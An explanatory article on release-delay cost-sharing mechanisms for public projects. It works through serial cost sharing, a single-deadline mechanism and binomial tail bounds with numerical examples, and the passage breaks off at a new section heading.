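# Proving that a mechanism's delay vanishes in large groups, and judging what the proof says about small ones

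## The problem: making people wait so that others will pay

Mechanism design is the area of economics and computer science that studies rules for group decisions where each person's preferences are private. Under such a rule, called a mechanism, people report how much an outcome would be worth to them, and the reports determine the outcome and what each person pays. One standard problem is the public project, such as a bridge or a piece of information, which costs a fixed sum to produce and which many people can then use without using it up. The group must decide whether to produce it and who pays for it.

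Free riding gets in the way. If everybody gets the project once it exists, each person can reason that "if the others pay, I get it for nothing, and if they don't, my money won't bring it about, so I do better to keep my money." *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lays out this reasoning. If enough people think this way, the project fails, even though all of them would have been glad to have it at their share of the cost. The problem is worse in large groups. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) recalls the standard result that when a group can't exclude anyone, joining is voluntary and the cost grows with the group, a voluntary agreement to provide the good becomes almost impossible as numbers rise.

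The usual remedy is to shut out people who do not pay, as a gated swimming pool does. According to Norman, this works because people who value the project highly have less reason to pretend otherwise when those who value it little get nothing. But exclusion is wasteful, because letting one more person read a piece of information, for example, costs nothing. The people shut out lose a benefit the group could have given them for free.

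Delay is a milder form of exclusion. The people who pay get the project at once, and the rest get it later for free. Guo, Yang and Babar introduced a model of this arrangement in *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020), and Guo, Goel and colleagues analyzed how it behaves in large groups in *Cost Sharing Public Project with Minimum Release Delay* (2023).

### Why a wait brings in money

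The 2020 model was motivated by the market for software bugs. Brokers buy news of a security flaw from whoever found it and sell protection to subscribers, usually for a flat annual fee, though subscribers who don't run Windows have little interest in a Windows flaw. Guo, Yang and Babar proposed a non-profit alternative in which the interested parties pool their money to buy each bug. The 2023 paper gives the example of financial companies that buy information about the latest hacks from security experts so they can prepare.

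In 2020, Guo and colleagues gave three reasons for a buyers' club of this kind to eventually share its information with non-payers rather than withhold it: the aim is to protect as many people as possible, sharing the information costs nothing, and free information attracts more members, which tends to lower what each payer owes. If non-payers got the information immediately, nobody would have a reason to pay, so the club makes them wait.

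The other case is a serial novel. An author names a sum and writes the book if readers together pay it. Readers who paid get each chapter as soon as it is ready, while everyone else waits a few days.

Suppose a piece of information costs 1, and having it for its whole useful life is worth 0.8 to a firm. The firm can pay 0.5 and have it now, or pay nothing and have it after a fraction t of that life has passed. Paying leaves the firm 0.3 better off, and waiting leaves it 0.8 × (1 − t) better off. The two are equal at t = 0.625, so with any shorter wait the firm does better by not paying. A designer who wants the 0.5 has to make non-payers wait at least that long, and a longer wait makes them worse off without raising more money from the firm.

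### The model and its three constraints

There are n people and a project that costs 1. The project has value over a period that runs from 0 to 1; for a bug, 0 is the moment of discovery and 1 the moment when the exploit expires. Each person has a valuation v between 0 and 1, which is what having the project for the whole period is worth to her. A mechanism gives her a release delay t and a payment p. Nobody can take information back once she has it, so she has the project from t to the end, and her utility is

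v(1 − t) − p.

A delay of 0 means that she gets the project at once, and a delay of 1 means that she never gets it. Valuations are at most 1, so people need to share the cost. Wang and Guo assume in *Public Project with Minimum Expected Release Delay*, a shorter account of the same model, that no one can afford the information alone. The formula also simplifies by spreading the value evenly over time. A bank may face most of its danger in the first days after a flaw comes to light, while a reader may hardly mind waiting a week for a chapter.

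The mechanism has to satisfy three constraints. They involve t(v) and p(v), the delay and payment a person gets when she reports v, with everyone else's reports held fixed.

*Strategy-proofness* means that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. For every true valuation v and every false report w,

v(1 − t(v)) − p(v) ≥ v(1 − t(w)) − p(w).

*Voluntary participation* (individual rationality in the literature) means that an honest person is never worse off taking part than staying away: v(1 − t(v)) − p(v) ≥ 0.

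*Budget balance* means that if the project is built, the payments add up to exactly 1, and if it is not built, every payment is 0 and every delay is 1. This must hold for every set of reports, not just on average.

Strategy-proofness is easy to lose, as an example from the 2020 paper shows. Four people value a bug at 0.9, 0.8, 0.26 and 0.26. A coordinator reads the reports and picks the shortest wait at which some group of people would split the cost equally. That wait is 0.625, at which the top two pay 0.5 each and the others wait. If the person who values the bug at 0.8 reports 0.26 instead, the only group that will split the cost is all four, with a wait of about 0.96 for anyone who declines. She gets the bug at once for 0.25, and her utility rises from 0.3 to 0.55.

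This lie leaves nobody waiting, since all four now pay, but misreporting makes it hard to calculate how long people will wait in a large group. That calculation starts from the distribution of true valuations, and if people shade their reports, the coordinator is working with some other distribution that nobody knows. Strategy-proofness lets the proof treat reports and valuations as the same thing.

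A rule that never builds anything meets all three constraints, so they do not single out a good mechanism. Serial cost sharing also meets them. It goes back to Moulin (1994), *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods*, and is a building block of the mechanism with the short waits.

### Myerson's rule: delays fix payments

Once the designer has chosen each person's delay, the requirement that people report honestly leaves almost no freedom in what to charge them. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, showed this for auctions of a single object, where the choice is who gets the object rather than how long each person waits. His version averages over the other bidders' valuations. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) give the version for strategy-proof mechanisms, where honesty must be optimal whatever the others do. The argument in those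 notes carries over directly to delays.

Take two valuations, w and a higher one v. A person with valuation v must not gain by reporting w, and a person with valuation w must not gain by reporting v. Writing out both conditions and collecting the payments in the middle gives

v(t(w) − t(v)) ≥ p(v) − p(w) ≥ w(t(w) − t(v)).

The left end has to be at least as large as the right end, and v is larger than w, so t(w) − t(v) cannot be negative. That is the first half of the rule: a person's delay never goes up when her report does. For the second half, let w move up towards v. Both ends close in on the same number, so each small drop in delay adds to the payment that drop times the valuation at which it happens. A person with valuation 0 pays nothing, because payments are never negative and voluntary participation rules out a positive one. Adding up from there gives

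p(v) = v(1 − t(v)) − ∫₀ᵛ (1 − t(z)) dz.

To check this against the earlier case, suppose that people who report below 0.8 wait 0.625 and people who report 0.8 or more don't wait. For a person with valuation 0.9, the integral is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, so the payment is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Everyone above the threshold pays the same 0.5, because the payment equals the threshold times the wait, 0.8 × 0.625.

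The formula implies that a person pays 0 if her delay is the same whatever she reports, so a strategy-proof mechanism can raise money only from people whose delays depend on their reports. It also implies that her payment is at most her valuation times the wait she avoids, t(0) − t(v). If reporting 0 would make her wait only 0.01 longer, she pays at most 0.01, and the mechanism needs at least a hundred such people to cover the cost. Short waits therefore require many payers, which is the reason for looking at large groups.

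People pay to avoid the wait, so those who pay never serve it, and if everybody pays, nobody waits. The prospect of delay can also work in committees that cannot use money. *Optimal Delay in Committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2012) studies two members who each hold private information and lean towards different options. It finds that the prospect of a long enough delay after any disagreement leads them to the efficient decision, and the delay never takes place.

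### Two ways to measure the loss

When some people do decline, the mechanism's drawback for the group is that they have to wait. Guo and co-authors measure this waiting in two ways. The *longest wait*, which they call max-delay, is the largest release delay in the group. The *total wait*, or sum-delay, is the sum of all the members' delays. Both depend on the members' valuations, so the aim is to minimise the expected value of one or the other.

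The longest wait and the total wait can rank mechanisms in opposite orders. Suppose that in a group of 500, one mechanism never gives the project to one person and gives it to the other 499 at once, so the longest wait and the total wait are both 1. Under another mechanism, 200 people wait 0.01 each and the rest do not wait, so the longest wait is 0.01 and the total is 2. Someone who cares about the worst-off member will prefer the second mechanism, and someone who adds up lost time will prefer the first.

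Failure also affects the longest wait and the total wait differently. If the project is not built, everyone's delay counts as 1, so the longest wait is 1 and the total wait among n people is n. With 500 people, a failure probability of 0.002 adds 0.002 to the expected longest wait and 1 to the expected total.

Neither measure depends on how much the people waiting value the project. A person with valuation 0.05 who waits half the period adds as much to the total wait as a person with valuation 0.9 who waits equally long. Under Myerson's rule, mostly people with low valuations wait, so the total wait tends to overstate the welfare loss, which is the sum of each person's delay times their valuation.

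### Valuations as random draws

Calculating an expected wait requires assumptions about how likely different valuations are. In their 2023 paper, Guo and colleagues assume that people's valuations are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and no draw affects another. They also assume that the distribution's density, f, has no jumps or infinitely steep stretches and is positive everywhere from 0 to 1, so a valuation has some chance of falling in any interval, however narrow. The designer knows the distribution and can use it to choose the mechanism before anyone reports a valuation. Strategy-proofness doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it has to hold for every set of valuations.

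With these assumptions, counting the people who will pay a given price becomes a coin-tossing problem. Write F(x) for the share of the distribution below x. Suppose that anyone who pays c gets the project at once and that anyone who does not will wait d. Paying is worthwhile if v × d is at least c, that is, if v is at least c/d, and a single draw meets that condition with probability q = 1 − F(c/d). The number B of people in the group who are willing to pay then follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q:

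P(B = j) = [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Its mean is nq and its standard deviation is the square root of nq(1 − q).

An example in the 2023 paper has 500 people with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, a wait of 0.01, and a price of 1/250, or 0.004. A person is willing to pay if her valuation is at least 0.4, so q is 0.6. On average 300 people are willing, with a standard deviation of about 11, and 250 are enough to cover the cost. Revenue would fall short only if the count were more than four standard deviations below the mean. The spread is this narrow because the valuations are independent, so unusually high and unusually low draws offset each other. As the group grows, the mean rises in proportion to n, but the standard deviation rises only in proportion to the square root of n.

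### Two meanings of "asymptotically optimal"

Results about large groups often carry the label "asymptotically optimal", and people use it for two different claims.

One sense of "asymptotically optimal" is that the loss itself goes to zero. With a suitable mechanism, the expected longest wait shrinks towards 0 as the group grows. No delay can be below 0, so a proof doesn't have to compare that mechanism with any other. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, uses the phrase in the same sense for a different public project problem. In that problem everybody can use the project, and the loss is surplus money that the mechanism collects and cannot hand back without spoiling the incentives. Guo proved that the share of welfare lost this way goes to zero whatever the valuations are, at a rate of order 1/log log n. The value of 1/log log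 n is about 0.55 for 500 people and 0.33 for a billion, so a loss that vanishes in the limit can shrink very slowly.

The other claim is that the loss approaches the smallest loss any permitted mechanism can have, which may well be more than zero. This claim fits the total wait, because the payments have to add up to 1 however large the group is, and raising that money always requires some waiting by people who decline to pay. Guo and co-authors write r* for the least total delay per unit of money raised. When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r* equals 1, so the expected total wait cannot fall below about 1, even in a very large group. Proving optimality here takes a lower bound that holds for every permitted mechanism and a mechanism that reaches it. Norman's result on fixed user fees is of the same type. In a large economy, a fixed fee does almost as well as the best mechanism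 compatible with voluntary participation and a balanced budget, but that best mechanism still turns away people who could be served at no cost.

Economists sometimes want a stronger property than either. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams (2002) call a trading rule worst-case asymptotic optimal when it drives the loss to zero at the fastest rate that any plausible mechanism can reach.

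The longest wait can vanish as the group grows even if the total wait does not. If a few hundred people share a total wait of about one period, each waits a few thousandths of the period. If a million people share the same total, each wait is too short to notice.

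## Choosing a mechanism to analyse: one deadline, then free access

To show that the longest wait can vanish, it is enough to find one mechanism for which it does, so a designer can pick whichever is easiest to analyse. Serial cost sharing is a natural starting point because it meets all three constraints and its outcome depends only on how many people will pay a given price. Its longest wait does not vanish, but the reason suggests a small change that fixes this.

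### Serial cost sharing step by step

Moulin designed serial cost sharing for a good that a group can produce in larger or smaller amounts. He compared it with a cruder rule, conservative equal costs, under which each person reports how much she wants, the group produces the smallest amount reported, and everyone splits the cost equally. The person who wants the least therefore limits everyone else. Moulin showed that if the group can exclude people, everyone prefers a rule that limits that person to the amount she asked for, charges her only for that amount, and lets the others have more.

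The procedure is short for a project that costs 1 and that the group either builds or doesn't. Ohseto (2000), in *Design of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, wrote it out as an algorithm for a wider class of mechanisms. With equal shares it runs like this:

1. Collect the valuations and offer the project to all n people at a price of 1/n each.
2. Remove, for good, anyone whose valuation is below the price.
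3. Divide the cost equally among the people who remain, and go back to step 2 with the new, higher price.
4. Stop when everyone who remains accepts the price, or when nobody remains. In the first case they pay and get the project. In the second the group doesn't build it.

Suppose five people have valuations of 0.9, 0.6, 0.45, 0.22 and 0.1. At a price of 0.2, the person at 0.1 drops out. The price for the other four rises to 0.25, and the person at 0.22 drops out. The remaining three accept a price of 1/3.

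Removing people for good does no harm, because the price only rises, and someone who refuses 0.2 would also refuse 0.25. The people left at the end are therefore the largest group in which everybody accepts an equal split. Its size is the largest k such that k people will each pay 1/k. Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good* that there is only one such group. (They call the mechanism "equal cost sharing with maximal participation".) If two different groups would each accept an equal split, the two combined would too, since everybody would pay less.

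Honesty is optimal because a person's own report has no effect on the price she faces. That price is 1/m, where m is the largest number such that at least m − 1 of the other people's reports are 1/m or more. If her valuation is at least 1/m, she joins m − 1 others and pays that price; otherwise she stays out. In the example, the person at 0.22 faces a price of 0.25, since three of the others would pay that much, and she is better off declining. Massó and colleagues give the general result that, when access is all or nothing, a mechanism is strategy-proof only if each person faces a cutoff that depends on the others' reports alone.

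Gailmard and Palfrey (2005), in *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods*, tested the mechanism in a laboratory and found that honest reporting explained individual behaviour very well. But the mechanism wasted more than a looser rule under which people pledged whatever they liked and got any excess back in proportion. The looser rule isn't strategy-proof, but it excludes nobody and lets people with high valuations pay more than the rest.

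Equal shares can stop a worthwhile project. Three people with valuations 0.45, 0.45 and 0.2 value the project at 1.1 in total, but the third won't pay 1/3 and the other two won't pay 1/2 each. Massó and colleagues calculated that the largest possible welfare loss among n people is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 5.8 times the project's cost for 500 people. That case needs valuations just below 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so random draws will hardly ever come close to it. According to *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* (Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues, 2018), no deterministic, strategy-proof and budget-balanced rule that treats equal people equally has a better worst case.

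### One low valuation is enough to make the longest wait 1

Under serial cost sharing, each person gets the project either at once or never, so their delay is 0 or 1. The longest delay is 0 only if all n people accept a price of 1/n. If even one person values the project at less than 1/n, the longest delay is 1, however much the others value it.

The probability that one person accepts 1/n is 1 − F(1/n). With independent valuations, the probability that all n accept is that number multiplied by itself n times, so

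expected longest wait = 1 − (1 − F(1/n))ⁿ.

A larger group lowers the price, but it also contains more people who might refuse, and the two effects cancel. Near zero, F(x) is roughly f(0) × x, where f(0) is the density of valuations at zero. The average number of people with valuations below 1/n is therefore about n × f(0)/n = f(0). The probability that there are none tends to e^(−f(0)), and the expected longest wait tends to 1 − e^(−f(0)).

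When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, f(0) is 1, and the expected longest wait is 0.651 for 10 people, 0.634 for 100 and 0.632 for 500. *Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) studies the all-or-nothing version of conservative equal costs, which builds only if everyone agrees to pay 1/n, and shows that its chance of building tends to e^(−f(0)). For evenly spread valuations this is about 0.368, which is 1 minus the limiting wait of 0.632.

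How much this matters depends on the distribution. The limit is above zero whenever f(0) is, but it can be tiny. One of Guo and colleagues' examples is a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. Its density at zero is about 0.000015, so the longest wait under serial cost sharing is about the same, and a designer who knew this was the distribution would have no reason to change anything. The delay becomes a problem when a fair number of people hardly care about the project, as a buyers' club should expect if it wants to attract members who don't pay.

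### Selling only the time before a deadline

The person at the bottom waits for the whole period because all of it is for sale. To address this, Guo and colleagues sell only part of the period. Their *single deadline mechanism* M(d) fixes a deadline d before anyone reports and treats the time before d as the project that people pay for. The time after d is free, subject to a condition.

Someone with valuation v for the whole period values access before d at d × v. M(d) runs serial cost sharing on these smaller valuations. It finds the largest k such that k people have d × v of at least 1/k, charges each of them 1/k, and gives them access before d. If there is no such k, the group doesn't build the project.

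A person gets free access after d only if the *other* people could have funded the project without her, meaning that serial cost sharing for the time before d still succeeds when her report is removed. Whether this condition holds and whether she pays together give four cases.

| Does she pay? | Could the others fund it without her? | When she gets the project |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | d |
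| Yes | No | 1 − d |
| No | No | Never; the group doesn't build it |

The person in the third row has paid for the time from 0 to d and has no right to the time after it. Because nobody can take information back from her at d, Guo and colleagues instead give her access for a period of the same length at the end, from 1 − d to 1. The two periods are worth the same to her in the model, which spreads value evenly over time. For a bug that does most of its damage in the first few days, the later period would be worth less, and she might regret paying.

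The four people from the first section have valuations 0.9, 0.8, 0.26 and 0.26. With d = 0.7, the time before the deadline is worth 0.63, 0.56, 0.182 and 0.182 to them. The four won't all pay 1/4, and no three will all pay 1/3, but the first two will pay 1/2 each. Both are indispensable, because the others wouldn't make up the money if either left. Each therefore loses the free part and gets the project at time 0.3. The other two are not indispensable, so they pay nothing and get it at time 0.7.

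This is a poor result for the group, because the waits add up to 2, while under plain serial cost sharing each of the four would have paid 0.25 and nobody would have waited. The second payer gets 0.56 − 0.5 = 0.06, less than the 0.26 × 0.3 = 0.078 that each non-payer gets. She still can't gain by pretending to value the project less, because without her contribution nobody gets it.

### Why free access depends on the other people

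Two simpler rules would spare the payers in this example their wait until 0.3, and each violates a constraint.

The first is to give everybody free access after d, even if nobody has paid. Guo and colleagues considered this in the paper that introduced the model. With the same four people and d = 0.5, the time before the deadline is worth at most 0.45 to anyone, so no group will split the cost. All four still get access at 0.5, so someone else has to pay for the project and the mechanism is not budget balanced.

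The second is to give everybody free access after d whenever the group raises the money. The budget then balances, but people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the second person's valuation is 0.6 instead of 0.8. At d = 0.7, access before the deadline is worth only 0.42 to her. If she reports honestly, she won't pay 0.5, the project falls through and she gets nothing. If she reports 0.8, she pays 0.5 and the project goes ahead. She then has access from the start, which is worth 0.6 to her, so she gains 0.1. She pays more than the early access is worth to her because the payment also secures free access after d.

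M(d) removes the temptation to exaggerate. Her report can still determine whether there is a project, but in that case she gets no free part, so by exaggerating she would pay 0.5 for something worth 0.42 to her.

The proof that M(d) is strategy-proof follows the same reasoning. The other people's reports determine whether a person gets the free part and the price, 1/m, at which she can have an extra stretch of length d. Her own report determines only whether she buys that stretch. Buying it gains her d × v − 1/m, where v is her valuation. The mechanism has her buy exactly when this gain, calculated from her report, is zero or more, so an honest report gives her the better of the two options. Myerson's formula gives the same price, which is the threshold valuation for buying times the drop in delay. The threshold is 1/(m × d), and buying shortens her wait by d, either from d to 0 or from 1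 to 1 − d, so the price is 1/m.

*Voluntary participation* holds because no one pays for the free part, and an honest person buys the extra time only when it is worth the price to her.

*Budget balance* holds when the cost sharing succeeds, because k people then pay 1/k each. When it fails, nobody pays, and nobody gets free access either, because any group that could fund the project without a given person could also fund it with her there, and the cost sharing would then have succeeded. So after a failure everyone's delay is 1.

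Gailmard and Palfrey cite Moulin's result that serial cost sharing withstands coordinated lies, in which several people misreport together, but M(d) does not withstand them. Suppose three people each value the project at 0.5, with d = 0.7. Each values the time before the deadline at 0.35 and pays 1/3 for it. All three are needed, because two people alone wouldn't pay 1/2 each, so all three get the project at time 0.3 and gain about 0.02 each. If all three report 1 instead, the price is still 1/3, but any two of them now appear willing to cover the cost without the third. All three then get the project at once and gain about 0.17 each. One person lying alone gains nothing, because a person's free part depends on what the other two report. This lie shortens the waits, so it doesn't undermine a claim that they are short. But the proof relies on strategy-proofness, which only guards against individual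 lies, so members who talk to each other may not report honestly.

### Earlier theorems cover access that is all or nothing

Some well-known results appear to rule out a mechanism like M(d). Ohseto studied strategy-proof mechanisms for a project from which people can be excluded, requiring voluntary participation and two further conditions. Roughly, the set of users must not shrink when people's valuations rise, and each person must be able to get in, or stay out, whatever the others report. For any such mechanism there is a *largest unanimous mechanism* under which everybody is at least as well off. A largest unanimous mechanism fixes in advance how each possible set of users would split the cost, and serves the largest set in which everybody accepts their share.

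Serial cost sharing is the largest unanimous mechanism with equal shares. According to Wang and colleagues, *Voluntary cost sharing for an excludable public project* (Deb and Razzolini, 1999) shows that it is the only strategy-proof mechanism with voluntary participation that treats people with equal valuations equally.

If that held when people can wait, M(0.7) could not exist, because it treats equals equally and is strategy-proof but gives the four people a different outcome from serial cost sharing. The theorems don't apply because, in Ohseto's model, a person either uses the project or does not. He derives that every user must pay something, whereas under M(d) the people who arrive at the deadline use the project and pay nothing. Wang and colleagues note that a delay strictly between 0 and 1 isn't a valid outcome in the all-or-nothing model. That model does describe the part of M(d)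 that people pay for, which is a project of length d with serial cost sharing inside it.

So the older theorems don't help find the best mechanism with delays, and the lower bound on the total wait needs a separate proof.

### One willing payer more than necessary

Anyone who misses the free part waits at least 1 − d, which is longer than d when d is below 0.5. For such d, M(d) keeps everyone's wait to d or less only if everyone gets the free part. This happens if at least k + 1 people would each pay 1/k for the time before d. Whichever person we leave out, at least k of these people remain and can fund the project without her, so she gets the free part.

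The condition is also necessary. If everyone gets the free part, the person with the highest valuation does too, which means that for some k there are k others who would each pay 1/k. She values the project at least as much as they do, so she would also pay 1/k, and therefore at least k + 1 people would pay 1/k.

The one extra person matters a great deal when d is small, because payers with nobody to spare lose the free part and wait until 1 − d. With d = 0.01, they wait until 0.99, so a project that is only just funded is nearly as bad for the longest wait as one that fails. For the four people above, no deadline provides a spare payer. If a fifth person with a valuation of 0.75 joins, then at d = 0.7 three people would pay 0.5 when two would be enough. Those three pay 1/3 each and get the project at once, and the other two get it at 0.7.

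The number of people who end up paying can differ from the k in this condition. In the earlier example with 500 people, evenly spread valuations and d = 0.01, about 300 people would pay 1/250, well over the 251 that the condition requires. The mechanism selects the largest group it can find, so it would typically end up with about 360 people paying a little under 0.003 each. We test k = 250 only because it is easy to calculate. Other values of k might pass even if 250 fails, so a proof that tests a single k overstates the risk.

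Fixing k in advance helps because the number B of people willing to pay 1/k then follows a binomial distribution. If B is at least k + 1, nobody waits longer than d. Otherwise, some people may wait much longer, possibly for the whole period. The proof therefore needs an upper limit on the probability that B is k or less, which a tail bound provides.

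## Choosing a tail bound

The tail bound must limit the probability that B, the number of people willing to pay 1/k, is at most k. Each person is willing with probability p. In the running example there are 500 people, p is 0.6 and k is 250, so we need to bound the probability that at most 250 people are willing when the average is 300.

For 500 people, a computer can add up the 251 binomial probabilities and get 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 260,000. But a proof about large groups has to cover every n, so it needs an upper bound on the probability that is simple enough to analyze as n grows. Several inequalities provide one, and they differ in what they assume about the people being counted and how much they overestimate the probability.

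### Markov's and Chebyshev's inequalities

Markov's inequality applies to any random quantity X that is never negative. For every s above 0,

P(X ≥ s) ≤ E[X]/s,

where E[X] is the average of X. If X were s or more too often, those cases alone would push the average above E[X].

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity is large, and here we worry about a count being small, so we apply it to the number of unwilling people. At most 250 people are willing exactly when at least 250 are unwilling. Since 200 people are unwilling on average, the probability of this is at most 200/250 = 0.8. The bound stays at 0.8 as the group grows if k remains half the group.

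Chebyshev's inequality is Markov's inequality applied to the squared distance from the mean. It requires only that the variance is finite:

P(|B − E[B]| ≥ s) ≤ Var(B)/s².

The variance of B is np(1 − p) = 120, and 250 is 50 below the mean, so Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 120/2,500 = 0.048. The bound is loose partly because it also covers the harmless event that 350 or more people are willing. If k stays at half the group, the bound is 24/n, which goes to zero slowly and is 0.0024 for a group of 10,000.

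### Applying Markov's inequality to an exponential

Squaring the distance before applying Markov's inequality improved the bound from 0.8 to 0.048. Using an exponential instead improves the bound much more, because an exponential grows faster than a square. According to *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018), this step goes back to Bernstein and is the core of almost every proof of a Chernoff bound. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018) gives the argument for the chance that a count is too high. The argument for a count that is too low is as follows, where a = k/n.

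1. Pick any number λ above 0. Then B ≤ k exactly when e^(−λB) ≥ e^(−λk). The quantity e^(−λB) is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives P(B ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) × E[e^(−λB)].
2. Split e^(−λB) into a product of n factors, one for each person. A person's factor is e^(−λ) if she is willing and 1 if she isn't. Because people are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, (1 − p + p e^(−λ))ⁿ.
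3. The inequality now holds for every λ, so choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Calculus gives e^(−λ) = a(1 − p)/(p(1 − a)).

Putting this value back in gives Chernoff's inequality. For k below np,

P(B ≤ k) ≤ e^(−n D(a||p)).

Here D(a||p) is the sum of two terms. The willing people contribute a × ln(a/p), and the unwilling people contribute (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

With a = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the best e^(−λ) is 2/3, so each person contributes a factor of √1.5 × 0.8, or about 0.9798. Raising this to the 500th power gives a bound of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for 500 people, which matches the figure Guo and colleagues give for this case.

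Independence matters only in step 2, where the average of a product must be at most the product of the averages. The bounds therefore also hold for negatively correlated variables, but not for people who tend to be willing together.

Hoeffding's inequality follows the same route but replaces the exact average in step 2 with a cruder limit. Suppose a random quantity X has mean zero and always lies in an interval of length c. Then E[e^(λX)] is at most e^(λ²c²/8), whatever the distribution inside the interval. The 8 arises because the variance of such a quantity can't exceed c²/4, and a Taylor expansion halves that. For a sum S of independent quantities, where the i-th lies in an interval of length cᵢ, choosing the best λ gives

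P(S ≤ E[S] − s) ≤ exp(−2s²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

A willing person counts as 1 and an unwilling person as 0, so every cᵢ is 1. For k below np, the bound on the number of willing people is therefore

P(B ≤ k) ≤ e^(−2n(p − k/n)²).

In the example the exponent is −2 × 500 × 0.01 = −10, and e^(−10) is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Chernoff's inequality, as stated above, applies to yes-or-no quantities that share one probability. Hoeffding's requires only that the quantities be independent and have known limits; they need not have the same distribution. People often confuse the two names. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) attributes this to a stronger theorem also in Hoeffding's 1963 paper, for independent quantities between 0 and 1, which is the same as Chernoff's bound when the quantities are yes-or-no trials. A reader who sees "Hoeffding's inequality" in a proof should check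 which formula the author means.

### What the exponent in Chernoff's inequality measures

D(a||p) is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when a equals p and grows as they move apart. In information theory, Mulzer explains, it measures the efficiency lost by using a code designed for one distribution on data that follow another. For counting willing payers, a comparison of two coins is more direct and also gives a second proof of the inequality.

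If each answer is yes with probability 0.6, a particular list of 500 answers with exactly 250 yeses has probability 0.6²⁵⁰ × 0.4²⁵⁰ = 0.24²⁵⁰. If each answer is a fair coin toss, the same list has probability 0.25²⁵⁰. The list is therefore less likely under 0.6 by a factor of 0.96²⁵⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the factor is smaller still for lists with fewer yeses. The probabilities of all lists with at most 250 yeses add up to no more than 1 under the fair coin, so they add up to no more than 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ under 0.6. This is Chernoff's bound. D(0.5||0.6), about 0.0204, is the average log-likelihood ratio per answer in favour of the fair coin over 0.6.

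The bound overshoots partly because the argument uses 1 for the total probability of the lists with at most 250 yeses, which is about 0.518 under the fair coin. Using 0.518 lowers the bound to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. *Central Binomial Tail Bounds* (2009) derives the same correction for events where the threshold is half of an even number of trials. The correction gives a minimum for the overshoot, a factor of about 1.93 for 500 trials that approaches 2 as the number of trials grows. The actual overshoot can be much larger.

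Hoeffding's exponent, 2(a − p)², is never larger than the relative entropy D(a||p), so Chernoff's bound is always at least as good. When a is close to p, D(a||p) is roughly (a − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). This equals Hoeffding's exponent when p is 1/2, the value at which a yes-or-no answer has the greatest variance. The difference between the exponents is small for p = 0.6 but large when almost everyone, or almost no one, is willing.

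### The bounds side by side

A second case shows how much p matters. There are again 500 people with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the deadline is now 0.34 and we look for people who will pay 1/3. Only those with valuations of about 0.98 or more will do so. We round their share to p = 0.02, which gives 10 such people on average. The mechanism needs four of them to keep everyone's wait within the deadline, so the bad event is that there are at most three.

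The table adds two more bounds. Bernstein's inequality applies to independent quantities that each stay within K of their means and whose variances sum to σ². The probability that their sum falls s or more below its mean is at most exp(−s²/(2σ² + 2Ks/3)). The other bound, a shorter form of Chernoff's that many textbooks give, is exp(−δ²np/2), where δ is the proportion by which the count falls short of its mean.

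| | At most 250 of 500 willing, p = 0.6 | At most 3 of 500 willing, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Chebyshev | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| Chernoff, textbook short form | 0.016 | 0.086 |
| Bernstein | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |
| Hoeffding | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.82 |
| Chernoff, with relative entropy | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.032 |
| Exact sum | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0098 |

In the first column, Hoeffding's bound is about a thousand times smaller than Chebyshev's. In the second, Chebyshev's is four times smaller than Hoeffding's, because it uses the actual variance of 9.8, while Hoeffding's allows for a variance of up to 125. The short form of Chernoff's bound is over 400 times larger than the full form in the first column. Someone checking the published 3.69 × 10⁻⁵ with the short form would get 0.016 and might wrongly conclude that the paper contained a mistake.

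Even the best of these bounds is about ten times the exact value in the first column. Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022) point out in *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* that this ratio has no upper limit. If k stays at half the group and p at 0.6, the ratio grows with the square root of n, from about 10 for 500 people to about 93 for 50,000. Hoeffding's inequalities have the same weakness. Bentkus (2004) recounts in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved on them until Talagrand added the missing factors in 1995.

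Chernoff's bound has the right exponential rate, so its tenfold overestimate has only a limited effect on the group size required. Zhu and colleagues recall a lower bound on the probability that is only n + 1 times smaller than Chernoff's bound, so no upper bound with a faster exponential rate can hold for every n. With k at half the group, Chernoff's bound falls by a factor of ten for every 113 people who join, so a designer who uses it instead of the exact sum asks for about 110 more people than necessary.

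An exponential bound can still be too weak to be useful. One of Mulzer's five proofs uses methods from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without exposing any individual. It gives the bound e^(1 − t²n/64), where n is the group size and t is the gap between the threshold and the mean as a share of the group. This has the same general shape as Hoeffding's bound and works as well for proving that the probability goes to zero. But with t = 0.1 and 500 people it comes to 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. At that t, the bound drops below 1 only above 6,400 people.

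### Which one to use

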